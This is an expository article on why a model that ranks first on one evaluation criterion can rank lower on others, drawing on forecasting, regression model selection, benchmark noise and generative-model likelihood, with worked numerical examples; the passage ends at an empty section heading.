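# Why a model that ranks first on one evaluation criterion may not rank first on others

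## What it means to rank models by a criterion

A model is a rule or program that turns inputs into outputs, such as a regression equation that predicts house prices, a weather service's forecasting system, or a language model that writes text. People choosing among models usually give each one a score and rank them by it. The top model often drops when they use a different score. The equation that matches past prices most closely may forecast next year's badly, and the language model with the best exam score may be the slowest or have the least reliable stated confidence. Statisticians, economists and machine-learning researchers have studied why this happens and found several quite different causes.

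### Criterion, metric, benchmark, ranking

Suppose a family wants a car that is cheap to run and decides to judge by fuel economy. Fuel economy is the *criterion*, the quality on which they compare the cars. Litres burned per 100 kilometres is a *metric*, a formula that turns a car's behaviour into a number for that criterion. A laboratory that puts every car through the same course of stops and speeds and then applies the formula has a *benchmark*, a fixed set of test items together with a metric. The *ranking* is the list of cars ordered from lowest fuel use to highest.

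The criterion, the metric and the benchmark can each change while the cars stay the same. A hatchback that burns 6 litres with four people aboard ranks above a minibus that burns 9 litres with nine aboard if the metric is total fuel, but below it if the metric is fuel per passenger (1.5 litres against 1). The criterion is fuel economy in both cases. Moving the test from city streets to a motorway changes the benchmark but keeps the metric, and hybrids lose much of their lead. If the family decides that luggage space matters more, they have changed the criterion, and there is little reason to expect the ranking to stay the same.

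Machine learning has made this kind of comparison routine. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) lists four components of a predictive benchmark: a learning problem, a standard dataset with separate parts for training and evaluation, a metric, and a public leaderboard. Its example is MNIST, in which a program has to identify the handwritten digit in a small greyscale image. The metric is accuracy, the share of images identified correctly, and current methods reach about 99.87%.

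Which criterion matters depends on what the model is for. Statisticians distinguish fit (how closely a model matches the data used to estimate it), prediction (how well it predicts new data) and inference (how well it recovers the true structure behind the data). A model can do well on one and badly on another.

### Log-likelihood, loss and perplexity

Many models produce probabilities instead of single answers. A language model, for instance, assigns a probability to every word that might come next. Researchers usually score such a model by how much probability it gave to what actually occurred. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), a standard textbook, states that the better of two language models is the one that assigns the higher probability to a test text that neither was trained on.

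The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it. Such products soon become too small for a computer to store, so researchers add logarithms instead of multiplying. For a text of n words, where the model gave the words that occurred the probabilities p₁ to pₙ:

- log-likelihood = (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n
- loss = −log-likelihood
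- perplexity = exp(loss)

If model A gives the three words "the cat sat" probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, the logarithms are −0.693, −1.386 and −2.079, which average −1.386. The loss is therefore 1.386 and the perplexity is 4, meaning that model A was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. Model B gives each word a probability of 0.3, so its loss is 1.204 and its perplexity is 3.33. Lower is better, so B ranks first, even though A gave the first word a much higher probability. A ranks second because of the last word, since logarithms fall steeply near zero and one badly predicted word can outweigh several good predictions.

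Log-likelihood, loss and perplexity always rank models in the same order, because each is a fixed transformation of the others. The ranking depends on the test text. Jurafsky and Martin advise that a model meant to transcribe chemistry lectures needs a test set of chemistry lectures. The ranking also depends on whether n in the formula counts words or word fragments, because averages per word and per word fragment are not comparable.

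Perplexity is popular largely because it takes little work to compute. Jurafsky and Martin consider *extrinsic* evaluation the best kind, which means building the model into an application, such as a speech recogniser, and measuring how much the application improves. That takes a lot of resources, so researchers fall back on *intrinsic* metrics, which need no application, and perplexity is the standard one. It is also back in public debate. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes using it to compare models from different AI developers and to inform shared safety standards. Pachocki is chief scientist at OpenAI, which published the loss of 13 of its own models on held-out code from its own codebase. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that this loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has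 fallen by about 0.156 a year since. These figures rank one company's models on that company's code, and they don't establish how far the ranking carries over to other qualities.

### Misspecified models

Modellers usually start with a family of models, which is a formula with adjustable parameters, and set the parameters from data. The family is *misspecified* if no setting of the parameters exactly matches the process that produced the data.

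*Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts* (Patton, 2019) gives an example in which the quantity to forecast, Y, equals X² plus random noise, and X follows a normal distribution with mean 1 and variance 1. The forecaster does not know that the relationship is quadratic and fits a straight line. The best line under squared error is Y = 2X. Under one loss function that weights errors more heavily at low forecasts, the best line is flatter, Y = 0.75 + X. Under another that weights errors more heavily at high forecasts, it is steeper, Y = −3 + 4X. The first line crosses the parabola at X = 0 and 2, the second at −0.5 and 1.5, and the third at 1 and 3, so each fits closely over a different range of X. Each line beats the other two under the loss function used to choose it.

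If the forecaster fits a parabola instead, all three loss functions select the same one, Y = X². This is because all three are *consistent* for the mean, which means that in expectation no forecast scores better than the true average of Y given what the forecaster knows. The loss functions selected different straight lines only because no straight line matches the parabola.

If one of the candidate models were exactly right, most accuracy metrics would rank it first. They disagree because the candidates are all wrong in different ways, and each metric weights the kinds of error differently.

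Patton's theorem applies to two forecasters when their models are correctly specified, the parameters contain no estimation error, and one forecaster knows everything the other knows and more. Under these conditions, their ranking by squared error is the same as their ranking by every other loss function that is consistent for the mean. If any condition fails, the ranking can depend on which of these loss functions is used.

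Estimation error alone can make the ranking of two models depend on the loss function. In one of Patton's simulations, the true process depends on its last five values. A model that uses all five, estimated from 36 monthly observations, beats a model that uses only two under squared error and similar loss functions. The two-value model wins under loss functions less similar to squared error because, although it omits three useful inputs, it has fewer parameters to estimate. Differences in information can have the same effect. Patton imagines one forecaster who sees a weak, regular signal and another who sees a rare but large crisis signal. Both use their information perfectly, but which one ranks higher still depends on the loss function. So "all the candidates are wrong" has to be read broadly enough to include models of the right form with imprecise parameters, and forecasts that are correct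 given their information but use different information.

Simplified models can rank in the same order under different loss functions. Patton also compares models that use one, two and five past values, each with the best parameters for its inputs and no estimation error. The five-value model ranks first and the one-value model last under every loss function plotted. Patton still thinks that rankings in realistic forecasting normally depend on the loss function, which seems right because forecasters seldom have a correct model and unlimited data.

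The discussion so far covers only accuracy. An exactly correct weather model could rank last on speed if it took a month to compute tomorrow's forecast.

### Rank correlation and dominance

Disagreement between two rankings can range from one swapped pair to a complete reversal. A *rank correlation* measures how closely the rankings agree, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. One such measure, Kendall's tau, is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Suppose one metric ranks four models A, B, C, D and another ranks them B, A, D, C. The metrics disagree on two of the six pairs, (A, B) and (C, D), and agree on the other four, so tau is (4 − 2) / 6 ≈ 0.33.

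Spearman's rho, the other common measure, is calculated from how far each model moves between the two rankings. Here every model moves one place, and rho is 0.6. The two coefficients are on different scales, so a tau from one study is not directly comparable with a rho from another.

Both numbers also leave out information that matters when choosing a model. The order A, D, B, C has a tau of 0.33 with A, B, C, D, the same as in the earlier example, but the winner changed in that example and stays the same here. With only four models, this much agreement can also easily arise by chance. Of the 24 possible orders, 9 have a tau of 0.33 or more with any given order, so a random order would agree at least this well more than a third of the time.

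Disagreement between criteria does not affect the choice between two models if one *dominates* the other, meaning it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. If model P answers 82% of questions correctly at a cost of $4 per thousand questions, Q answers 80% at $6, and R answers 78% at $1, then P dominates Q, and nobody who cares only about accuracy and cost has a reason to pick Q. Neither P nor R dominates the other, so choosing between them requires deciding whether four more percentage points of accuracy are worth an extra $3 per thousand questions.

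One model is less likely to dominate another, or lead on every criterion, as criteria are added. If five criteria were independent, one of two models would lead on all five in only one of 16 comparisons on average. Accuracy alone can be measured by many criteria. *Generic Conditions for Forecast Dominance* (2018) starts from the statistician Leonard Savage's result that infinitely many scoring functions are consistent for the mean, meaning that forecasting the true mean gives the best expected score. Users don't have to choose among these functions if one forecast is best under all of them, but they do if it leads only under squared error.

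### Disagreement or noise

Two rankings can also differ when the criteria don't conflict, because the items in a benchmark are a sample, and another sample would have given somewhat different scores. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the items as random draws from a much larger imagined pool, so the score estimates the model's average over that pool. The standard error is roughly the typical distance between the estimate and that average. For answers that are either right or wrong, it is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share correct and n is the number of items.

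A model that gets 160 of 200 items right has an accuracy of 80%, with a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200), or 2.8 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side, from about 74.5% to 85.5%. Suppose a second model scores 84% on the same items. Treating the two scores as independent gives the 4-point gap a standard error of 3.8 points and a 95% interval from −3.5 to 11.5 points. This interval includes zero, so these scores are not enough to tell which model is better.

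Miller recommends comparing the models more precisely by taking the difference between their scores on each question. Models tend to do badly on the same questions, and the subtraction removes that shared difficulty. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' answers, the interval shrinks to between −1.3 and 9.3, which still includes zero. At the same correlation, a 4-point gap would need about 355 questions before the interval excluded zero.

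Miller shows how noise can look like a conflict between benchmarks by comparing two fictional models, Galleon and Dreadnought, on three real tests. Galleon leads by 2.5 points on MATH, a set of 5,000 mathematics problems. Dreadnought leads by 3.1 points on HumanEval, which has 164 coding problems, and by 2.7 on MGSM, a set of school mathematics questions in several languages. Only the lead on MATH is larger than its margin of error, so the results don't establish which model is better on the other two tests, even though a reader who counted wins would choose Dreadnought.

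The simple formula tends to overstate the precision of a score. MGSM's 2,500 questions are translations of 250 questions, and a model that fails one in French will probably fail it in German. When Miller accounted for this with real models, the standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) used simulated benchmarks with known true accuracy to show that, with 100 items, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. When a model gets every item right, even if there are only 20, the formula gives an interval of zero width, which implies that there is no uncertainty about the model's accuracy. The paper recommends alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which runs from 73.9% to 85.0% for 160 correct answers out of 200, a slight correction at that sample size.

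Language models also add noise of their own, because many of them pick their words partly at random. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing evaluation results, warns that scores from two runs of the same model can differ by more than the published gap between two models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing, from the same year, that the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small. If so, accurate confidence intervals would be about 1.7 to 2.5 times as wide.

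More data makes it possible to distinguish noise from real disagreement, because noise shrinks towards zero as the number of items grows. A conflict such as the one among Patton's straight lines remains however much data is added, since Patton's results describe averages over unlimited data.

### From a score to a claim

If model A scores higher than model B on a benchmark, that shows only that A did better on those items by that metric. Freiesleben and Zezulka set out conditions that support a somewhat broader claim: the items are independent draws from one population, the developers did not use them to build the models, and there are enough of them. If these conditions hold and the gap is larger than the noise, one can expect A to do better on new items of the same kind. Any claim beyond that needs further assumptions, which Freiesleben and Zezulka want researchers to state and defend one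 by one. A's lead does not by itself imply that A will lead by another metric, on another benchmark, in daily use, or in an overall table that combines several rankings.

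## Why the best-fitting, best-predicting and most truthful statistical models differ

Different models can rank first on fit, prediction and inference, even when error is measured the same way for all three and no one has made a mistake. Linear regression is the clearest example because it is simple enough to work out all three exactly.

### Fit and prediction

Linear regression predicts a quantity as a weighted sum of inputs. The usual method, least squares, picks the weights (the coefficients) that minimize the average squared error on the available data. That average is the *training error*, and it makes a model look better than it is. Suppose two thermometers in the same room read 19 and 21 degrees, and the model is a single number that estimates the temperature. Least squares picks 20, which has an average squared error of 1. If the room is actually at 19.5 degrees, the true value has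 an average squared error of 1.25. The least squares estimate fits the readings better than the true value does because it has matched some of the noise.

How much noise it matches depends on the number of coefficients. Suppose there are n observations with independent noise of variance σ², and a model with p coefficients that includes every input that matters. The noise can vary in n independent directions, one per observation, and contributes σ² of squared error in each on average. Least squares can adjust its predictions in p directions, and it cancels the noise in those completely. The remaining squared errors add up to (n − p)σ², which per observation is:

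- expected training error = σ²(1 − p/n)

Now suppose someone measures the same n cases again. The fresh noise adds σ² per observation. The noise that the model matched the first time, pσ² in total, has become an error in its predictions. The old and new noise are unrelated, so their squares simply add:

- expected error on new responses = σ²(1 + p/n)

If three models are fitted to 50 observations with a noise variance of 4, and the smallest already includes everything that matters, the model with 5 coefficients has an expected error of 3.6 on the data used to fit it and 4.4 on new data. With 25 coefficients the errors are 2 and 6, and with 50 they are 0 and 8. The larger models fit better but predict worse, which statisticians call *overfitting*, so the three models rank in opposite orders on fit and prediction.

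Most real models also leave something out, which on average adds the same amount, b, to both errors. An extra input lowers the expected training error whether or not it is relevant, but it lowers the error on new responses only if it reduces b by more than σ²/n, the error added by estimating one more coefficient.

A model that makes no errors on its training data can still predict well. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, describes an early example in which the task was to read handwritten ZIP code digits from images of 256 pixels. A support vector machine, which looks for the boundary with the widest gap between classes, was given products of up to four pixel values as extra inputs and classified every training image correctly. It misread 4.1% of new images, compared with 5.1% for a neural network built by hand for the same data and 6.2% for a standard random forest, which takes a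 vote among many decision trees.

Once p exceeds n, infinitely many sets of coefficients can fit the data perfectly, and how well the model predicts depends on which set the method picks. Suppose the inputs are independent and normally distributed, and the new cases have new inputs as well as new noise. When p is below n, fitting the noise adds σ²p/(n − p − 1) to the prediction error, which becomes very large as p approaches n. When p is above n and the method picks the perfect fit with the smallest coefficients, the noise adds σ²n/(p − n − 1), which shrinks as p increases. With 50 observations and a noise variance of 4, the added error is 4.2 for 25 coefficients, 192 for 48 and 0.45 for 500.

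Choosing small coefficients also shrinks the estimates of real effects, so the largest model is not necessarily the best. But when this shrinkage does little harm, the error on new data rises as the number of coefficients, p, approaches the number of observations, n, and falls again as p grows beyond n, a pattern called *double descent*. A model with zero training error can therefore make excellent predictions or useless ones.

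### When a false model predicts better

Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, argues that researchers in many fields confuse a model's ability to explain, which here means to test a causal hypothesis, with its ability to predict. The expected squared error of a prediction is the sum of the noise, which no model can remove; the squared bias, which comes from using the wrong form of model; and the variance, which comes from estimating the coefficients on a limited sample. A researcher who wants an explanation tries to keep the bias low, while one who wants predictions tries to minimise the sum of the squared bias and the variance, and may do so with a model they know to be wrong.

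Suppose the true process is

Y = x₁ + 0.5x₂ + noise,

where the noise has variance 4 and the inputs are standardised (mean 0 and variance 1) with a correlation of 0.9. There are 50 observations. One analyst uses both inputs and another drops x₂. Since x₁ can stand in for most of x₂, dropping it loses only 1 − 0.9² = 0.19 of its variance. The bias costs 0.5² × 0.19 = 0.0475, and estimating one coefficient fewer saves 4/50 = 0.08, so the false model predicts better. A third analyst uses both inputs plus eight others that have nothing to do with Y.

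| Model | Expected training error | Expected error on new responses | Average estimate of the coefficient of x₁ (truth: 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ only | 3.97 | 4.13 | 1.45 |
| x₁ and x₂ | 3.84 | 4.16 | 1.00 |
| x₁, x₂ and eight irrelevant inputs | 3.20 | 4.80 | 1.00 |

The largest model fits best, the smallest predicts best, and the middle one has the true form.

The false model's coefficient on x₁ is too high by 0.45 (0.5 × 0.9) because it includes part of the effect of x₂. This error barely affects predictions of Y from an observed x₁, since x₂ nearly always moves with x₁. But someone who plans to change x₁ while x₂ stays the same would expect an effect 45% larger than the real one.

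With 50 observations, the false model's estimate of that effect typically has a smaller error than the true model's. The inputs are so similar that 50 observations can hardly separate their effects, and the true model's estimate has a standard error of 0.65. The false model's typical (root-mean-square) error is 0.53, including bias. But its 95% confidence interval contains the true value only about two-thirds of the time, so an analyst who trusts it will be overconfident. As the number of observations grows, the true model's estimate keeps approaching the true value, while the false model's estimate settles on 1.45. With 85 or more observations, the true model both predicts better and estimates the coefficient of x₁ better.

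According to Shmueli, leaving out a relevant input improves predictions when the data are noisy, the input's effect is small, the inputs are highly correlated, or the sample is small. Social science studies often meet several of these conditions at once.

Shmueli also quotes a view that, with unlimited data, there may be no significant difference between finding the true structure and predicting well. That is right for the example above, but not if the data lack one of the causes. In an example Shmueli takes from the economist Rainer Winkelmann, a researcher wants to know whether health insurance leads people to see the doctor more often. People in poor health may be more likely both to buy insurance and to see the doctor. Insurance status then helps predict doctor visits however large the sample, but its coefficient mixes the effect of insurance with that of poor health. If nobody measured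 health, more data of the same kind won't separate the two effects.

Explaining and predicting can even require different inputs. The price of oil may explain this month's airfares, but someone forecasting next month's airfares doesn't yet know next month's oil price. Economists who studied what determines the final price in online auctions left out the number of bidders because it depends on other variables in the model, but someone forecasting that price halfway through an auction benefits from including the number of bidders so far.

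Researchers seldom check predictions separately. Shmueli and a co-author searched 1,072 papers from two leading information systems journals and found 52 empirical papers that made predictive claims. Only seven of those 52 had properly built or tested a predictive model.

### AIC and BIC

Analysts don't know the true process, so they need a rule that chooses among models using only the data. Two popular rules are the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). Both start from fit and add a penalty for size. If k is the number of estimated parameters and ln L is the log-likelihood at the best-fitting parameters, summed over the n observations instead of averaged, then:

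- AIC = 2k − 2 ln L
- BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L

The model with the lowest value wins.

AIC's penalty corresponds to the gap between the two error formulas for regression. The gap is 2σ²p/n per observation, or 2p over all n observations if we measure squared error in units of σ². When the noise is normal with known variance, −2 ln L is the sum of squared training errors in the same units, plus a constant. Adding 2 per coefficient therefore turns a measure of fit into an estimate of the error on new data. This matches AIC's purpose as Shmueli describes it, because Akaike wanted a model that predicts future data well and did not require it to be true.

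BIC approximates a different quantity from AIC, the likelihood of the data averaged over the parameter values that a model allows. The philosopher Elliott Sober, whom Shmueli quotes, concluded that we have to decide which quantity we want before asking which criterion is better. With eight or more observations, BIC's penalty per parameter is larger than AIC's, and it grows with the sample size.

The larger penalty makes BIC better at excluding irrelevant inputs. An irrelevant input lowers −2 ln L by more than 2 about 16% of the time by chance, so AIC keeps it that often however much data there is. BIC keeps it about 5% of the time with 50 observations and 0.9% of the time with 1,000. If the true model is among the candidates, the probability that BIC picks it approaches 1 as the amount of data grows. Statisticians call such a selection rule *consistent*, a different sense of the word from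 a loss function being consistent for the mean.

AIC is not consistent, but it is *minimax-rate optimal* for estimating the regression function: as the sample grows, its worst-case error shrinks at the fastest rate any method can achieve. BIC does not have this property, and the two-input example shows why. The model with both inputs is true, and with 200 observations it also predicts better than the model with x₁ alone. AIC selects it about 55% of the time and BIC only about 22%. With 2,000 observations, both nearly always select it.

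Yang (2005) proved in *Can the strengths of AIC and BIC be shared?* that no selection rule can be both consistent and minimax-rate optimal. BIC shows the conflict most clearly. If omitting an input would raise the prediction error by slightly less than σ² ln n / n, BIC will often drop it, even though keeping it would raise the error by only σ²/n. Dropping the input can therefore add about ln n times as much error as keeping it, or 7 times as much with 1,000 observations and 14 times with a million. A rule with a fixed penalty avoids this growing loss, but it continues to include irrelevant inputs at a fixed rate as the sample grows. Yang's theorem also applies to more sophisticated rules, including those that set the penalty from the data.

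The theorem concerns the worst case over all possible true processes, so useful compromises are still possible. *Parametric or nonparametric?* (2012) proposes an index for estimating whether one of the candidate models has the true form or the truth is more complicated than any of them. BIC suits the first situation and AIC the second. If the index distinguishes the two situations correctly, using it to choose between BIC and AIC gives efficient predictions in both once the sample is large.

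The model BIC chooses may not be the best predictor, even with unlimited data. *Counterexamples to Parsimony and BIC* constructs pairs of regression models whose likelihood ratio stays bounded as the sample grows. The probability that BIC picks the smaller model then approaches 1, but the larger model better predicts an independent copy of the data.

### Reading a predictive model for causes

With hundreds of inputs, there are too many possible models to compare one by one. The *lasso* selects inputs and estimates their coefficients in a single step, by minimising the average squared training error plus λ times the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. This sets many coefficients to exactly zero, and a larger λ leaves fewer inputs in the model. Analysts usually choose λ by cross-validation, which means repeatedly setting aside part of the data and checking which value predicts it best.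 The inputs left in the model are not necessarily the ones that matter.

Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2006), in *High-dimensional graphs and variable selection with the Lasso*, proved that this conclusion can be wrong even in a very simple case, where the inputs are independent of one another and only one is related to the quantity to predict. As the numbers of observations and inputs grow, the λ that predicts best selects the wrong set of inputs with probability approaching 1, because it includes many irrelevant ones.

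The model that predicts best can include irrelevant inputs. Suppose there are 100 observations, a noise variance of 1, one relevant input with a coefficient of 1 and 50 irrelevant ones, all standardised and exactly uncorrelated in the sample. Least squares would typically give each irrelevant input a coefficient about 0.1 above or below zero. The lasso moves every coefficient towards zero by the same amount and removes any that reach it. Predictions are best when that amount is about 0.17, which leaves about four irrelevant inputs in the model on average. An amount of 0.33 would remove all 50 about 95% of the time, but it would also reduce the relevant input's coefficient to about 0.67 and raise the expected error on new data from 1.05 to 1.12. The error rises because shrinking the relevant coefficient that much harms predictions more than keeping a few irrelevant inputs with tiny coefficients.

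Meinshausen and Bühlmann show that using a larger λ can identify the true inputs if few inputs are relevant, their effects are not too weak, and the correlations meet certain conditions. The conflict also depends on the method. They cite an earlier result that, when the penalty counts the inputs in the model instead of adding up their coefficients, cross-validation can identify the true inputs if the analyst sets aside a suitable amount of data.

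Correlated inputs also make it hard to tell from an accurate model which variables matter. Economists divided homes from the American Housing Survey into ten groups of about 5,000 and used the lasso to predict house values in each from 150 variables. Accuracy was about the same in all ten groups, and the lasso left out more than half the variables each time, but which ones it left out varied greatly. Floor area and the number of rooms, for instance, contain much of the same information, so chance differences between samples can determine which one the lasso keeps. Someone who saw a single group might have concluded that a variable was irrelevant to house prices when the lasso had only selected a close substitute. In an ordinary regression with both variables, large standard errors would have warned of this, but the lasso's usual output includes no such warning.

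The lasso's accurate predictions show that it found some real structure in the housing data, but they don't show which variables make up that structure, let alone how adding a room would change a house's value.

### Breiman's "two cultures" and the replies

Breiman called this multiplicity the Rashomon effect, after a Japanese film in which witnesses agree on the facts of an incident but tell very different stories about it. There are about 140,000 ways to choose 5 inputs out of 30, and usually many of the resulting equations have errors within 1% of the lowest, but each leads to a different conclusion about which inputs matter.

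Breiman raised the effect as part of a broader criticism of how statisticians judged models. He divided statisticians into two cultures. Members of the first assume that a particular kind of random process produced the data, fit a model of that kind and draw conclusions from its coefficients. Members of the second treat the process as unknown and judge an algorithm by its accuracy on new cases. Breiman estimated that 98% of statisticians belonged to the first culture and thought that the profession should move towards the second.

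Breiman's main argument is that a fitted model's coefficients describe the model, and they describe nature only if the model resembles nature. The usual tests of fit are too weak to establish that resemblance. When Breiman simulated data with seven inputs and controlled curvature, standard tests did not reject a linear model until the curvature was extreme. Testing predictions on new cases is a more direct check and requires no assumptions about the form of the true process.

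One of Breiman's examples uses 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom died, and 19 possible predictors. Guessing that everyone survives gives an error rate of 20.6%. Logistic regression, the standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, had an error rate of 17.4% on patients left out of the fitting, and variables 7 and 11 were the most important judging by its coefficients. Using only those two raised the error rate to 22.9%, worse than guessing that everyone survives. A random forest had an error rate of 12.3%, and its most important variables were 12 and 17. Using either one alone gave an error rate of 14.3%. Breiman concluded that better predictions come with more reliable information about the underlying mechanism.

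The example is good evidence against trusting the coefficients of a model that hardly beats guessing, but weaker evidence that the forest found the mechanism. The errors of the forest and the regression differ by about eight patients. Variables 12 and 17 are also so highly correlated that either can replace the other, so the forest at most narrowed the candidates down to the pair.

The journal printed replies alongside Breiman's paper. Bradley Efron, who had worked on the same hepatitis data, noted that variable 12 or 17 had appeared as important in 60% of repeated analyses on resampled data, but variable 19 had in 59%. He asked what "important" means in such cases. Bruce Hoadley, of the credit-scoring company Fair, Isaac, went further. In his experience, if one accurate model relies on a variable, somebody can build an equally accurate one without it, which would make importance a property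 of the model rather than of the world. In his rejoinder, Breiman agreed that variable importance still lacked a satisfactory theoretical definition.

Hoadley was otherwise sympathetic, and described a credit-scoring model that predicted better than a smaller, more traditional scorecard despite lacking the usual signs of good inference. Only one of its 162 weights was statistically significant at the 5% level, and its confidence intervals were useless. Yet it predicted better on the original test sample and on samples from one, two and three years later. Fair, Isaac's customers wanted to know who would repay, so the insignificant weights were no reason to reject the model.

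David Cox disagreed with Breiman most strongly. Cox accepted that a black box may be best when new cases closely resemble the old ones, as in short-term economic forecasting or flood warnings. But people often want predictions for conditions that the data don't cover, such as how many cancers would be avoided if doctors used 10% fewer X-rays. Accuracy on held-out data can't answer that question, because the held-out patients had the usual number of X-rays. Answering it requires some understanding of the underlying process. Breiman agreed on this point, but replied that Cox was wrong to treat short-term forecasting as nearly the only use for algorithmic models.

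Bradic and Zhu (2021), in *Comments on Leo Breiman's paper "Statistical Modeling"*, recall that statisticians met Breiman's paper with some scepticism and a good deal of disbelief, and think that the success of deep learning has left the profession facing the same choice again. *The Two Cultures*, a reply written 20 years after Breiman's paper, calls his observations important and timely but objects that prediction is only one component of science.

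Breiman was right that predictions can expose a bad explanation. If a model does no better than a trivial guess on new cases, its coefficients need other support, which a randomised trial can sometimes provide. Suppose a large trial finds that a drug raises survival from 80% to 84%. The best guess for every patient is still "survives", with or without the drug, so knowing who took it does not make the guesses more accurate. By the standard Breiman applied to the hepatitis regression, the drug would look irrelevant, although it saves four patients in every hundred. The evidence for its effect comes from the random assignment of patients, which predictive accuracy does not measure.

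A model that predicts better than its rivals is not necessarily closer to the truth. In the two-input example, the false model predicted better, and in the housing data, ten different selections of variables predicted about equally well. Predictive accuracy is therefore more useful for ruling out explanations than for choosing among those that remain.

Many decisions require only an accurate prediction, even if the model behind it doesn't describe the true causes. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, compare a policymaker considering paying for a rain dance during a drought with one who sees clouds and is deciding whether to take an umbrella. The first needs to know whether dancing causes rain, while the second needs to know only how likely rain is and can use the most accurate forecast without knowing why it works. Shmueli recommends choosing the goal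 before building a model and reporting both the model's explanatory and predictive quality, so that readers with a different goal can judge it.

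## What a high likelihood does and does not show about a generative model

A *generative model* assigns a probability to every possible example of some kind, such as every photograph of a certain size or every passage of text. It can also draw new examples, called *samples*, at random according to those probabilities. People use generative models to create pictures, repair damaged ones, compress files, sort images into classes and write text.

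A generative model that gives unseen data a high log-likelihood does not necessarily draw convincing samples, as Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015) showed in *A Note on the Evaluation of Generative Models*. Researchers have long compared models by log-likelihood because a model can give real data a high probability only if it has learned what real data look like, and they reasoned that such a model should also draw convincing samples. Theis and colleagues argued that log-likelihood, the look of the samples and the Parzen window estimate, a popular substitute for log-likelihood, are largely independent of one another when the data have many dimensions, meaning that each example takes many numbers to describe. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 dimensions, because each pixel needs a value for red, green and blue.

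Image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, but many models treat the values as continuous and assign them a probability density, which has no upper limit. Without learning anything about pictures, such a model could raise its log-likelihood without limit, even on test images, by putting ever narrower spikes of density on the whole numbers. The usual remedy is to add random noise between 0 and 1 to every value. The average log-density on the noisy images is never higher than the log-likelihood of a matching model for the original whole-number images. With logarithms to base 2, the negative of the matching model's log-likelihood is the average number of bits needed to store an image without loss. So a high likelihood does show one practical merit, that the model would compress such images well.

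### One Gaussian, three best fits

A model that maximises log-likelihood also minimises the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* between the data and the model. If p is the true distribution of the data and q is the model, then

- KL(p‖q) = the average over the data of [ln p(x) − ln q(x)]

The first term does not depend on the model, so making the divergence small means making the average of ln q(x) large. Two other measures of the distance between distributions are common in training generative models. The *Jensen–Shannon divergence* (JSD) compares both distributions with their equal mixture, m = (p + q)/2:

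- JSD = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m)

The *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) uses a function k that is large when two points are close together. With x and x′ drawn from the data, and y and y′ drawn from the model,

- MMD² = average k(x, x′) − 2 × average k(x, y) + average k(y, y′)

which is near zero when points from the model lie as close to the data as the data lie to one another.

Theis and colleagues generated data from a mixture of Gaussian (bell-shaped) clusters and fitted a single round Gaussian to it by minimizing each measure. The KL fit covered all the data, along with a lot of empty space between the clusters. The JSD and MMD fits each matched one cluster well and missed the rest.

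A one-dimensional example shows where the difference comes from. Suppose 80% of the data form a cluster around 0 and 20% form a cluster around 10, each with a standard deviation of 1. The Gaussian with the highest likelihood has the same mean as the data, 2, and the same standard deviation, 4.1. A narrower Gaussian matches the larger cluster exactly and leaves out the smaller one.

| Model | Average log-likelihood (higher is better) | JSD (lower is better) |
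|---|---|---|
| Broad: mean 2, standard deviation 4.1 | −2.8 | 0.25 |
| Narrow: mean 0, standard deviation 1 | −11.4 | 0.07 |

The narrow model gives a point at 10 a log-density of about −51, and there are enough such points to make its average log-likelihood very low. In the JSD, the mixture m includes half of the true distribution, so a point that the model misses can add at most ln 2 to the average. The second half of the formula grows when the model puts probability where there is almost no data. About 41% of the broad model's samples fall more than three units from both centres, a region that contains less than 0.3% of the data.

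If the candidates had included mixtures of two Gaussians, all three measures would have selected the true mixture, given enough data. They select different models because a single Gaussian is misspecified, as Patton's straight lines were.

The JSD is closely related to generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network produces images and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. The toy example therefore suggests that a model trained for likelihood will produce more odd-looking samples than the same model trained as a GAN. Which is better depends on the use. A compression program must assign a reasonable probability to every image it might be given, while a program that fills a hole in a photograph needs only one plausible filling.

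### Good samples from a model with a poor likelihood

The easiest way to produce convincing pictures is to store the training images and return one at random. Theis and colleagues turn this lookup table into a model with a proper density by adding Gaussian noise too faint to see. With N stored images x₁ to x_N and noise of standard deviation ε, the density is the average of N narrow Gaussians, one centred on each stored image. Every sample looks like a real photograph because it is a stored image plus this faint noise.

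Every sample from this model could pass for a photograph, but the model assigns a new photograph a far lower likelihood than a model of pure static does. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 on the scale from 0 to 255, and the closest stored image differs from the new photograph by 20 levels per value (root mean square), the photograph's log-likelihood is at most −3,072 × (0.92 + 20²/2), or about −617,000. Under the static model, in which every value from 0 to 255 is equally likely, it is −3,072 × ln 256, or about −17,000.

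Someone judging by eye might try to detect the lookup table by showing each sample next to the most similar training image, but this catches only crude copying. Researchers usually measure similarity by the distance between pixel values, which can change a lot when the picture hardly changes. Theis and colleagues cut a 28 by 28 window from each of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, then moved the window by one to four pixels and looked up the closest original. In their examples, a two-pixel shift was enough to make the closest original a different picture. A table of slightly shifted training images would therefore pass the check. So would a model that has learned to draw only a tiny fraction of all plausible images, because nobody looks at enough samples to notice what is missing.

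### Good likelihood from a model with poor samples

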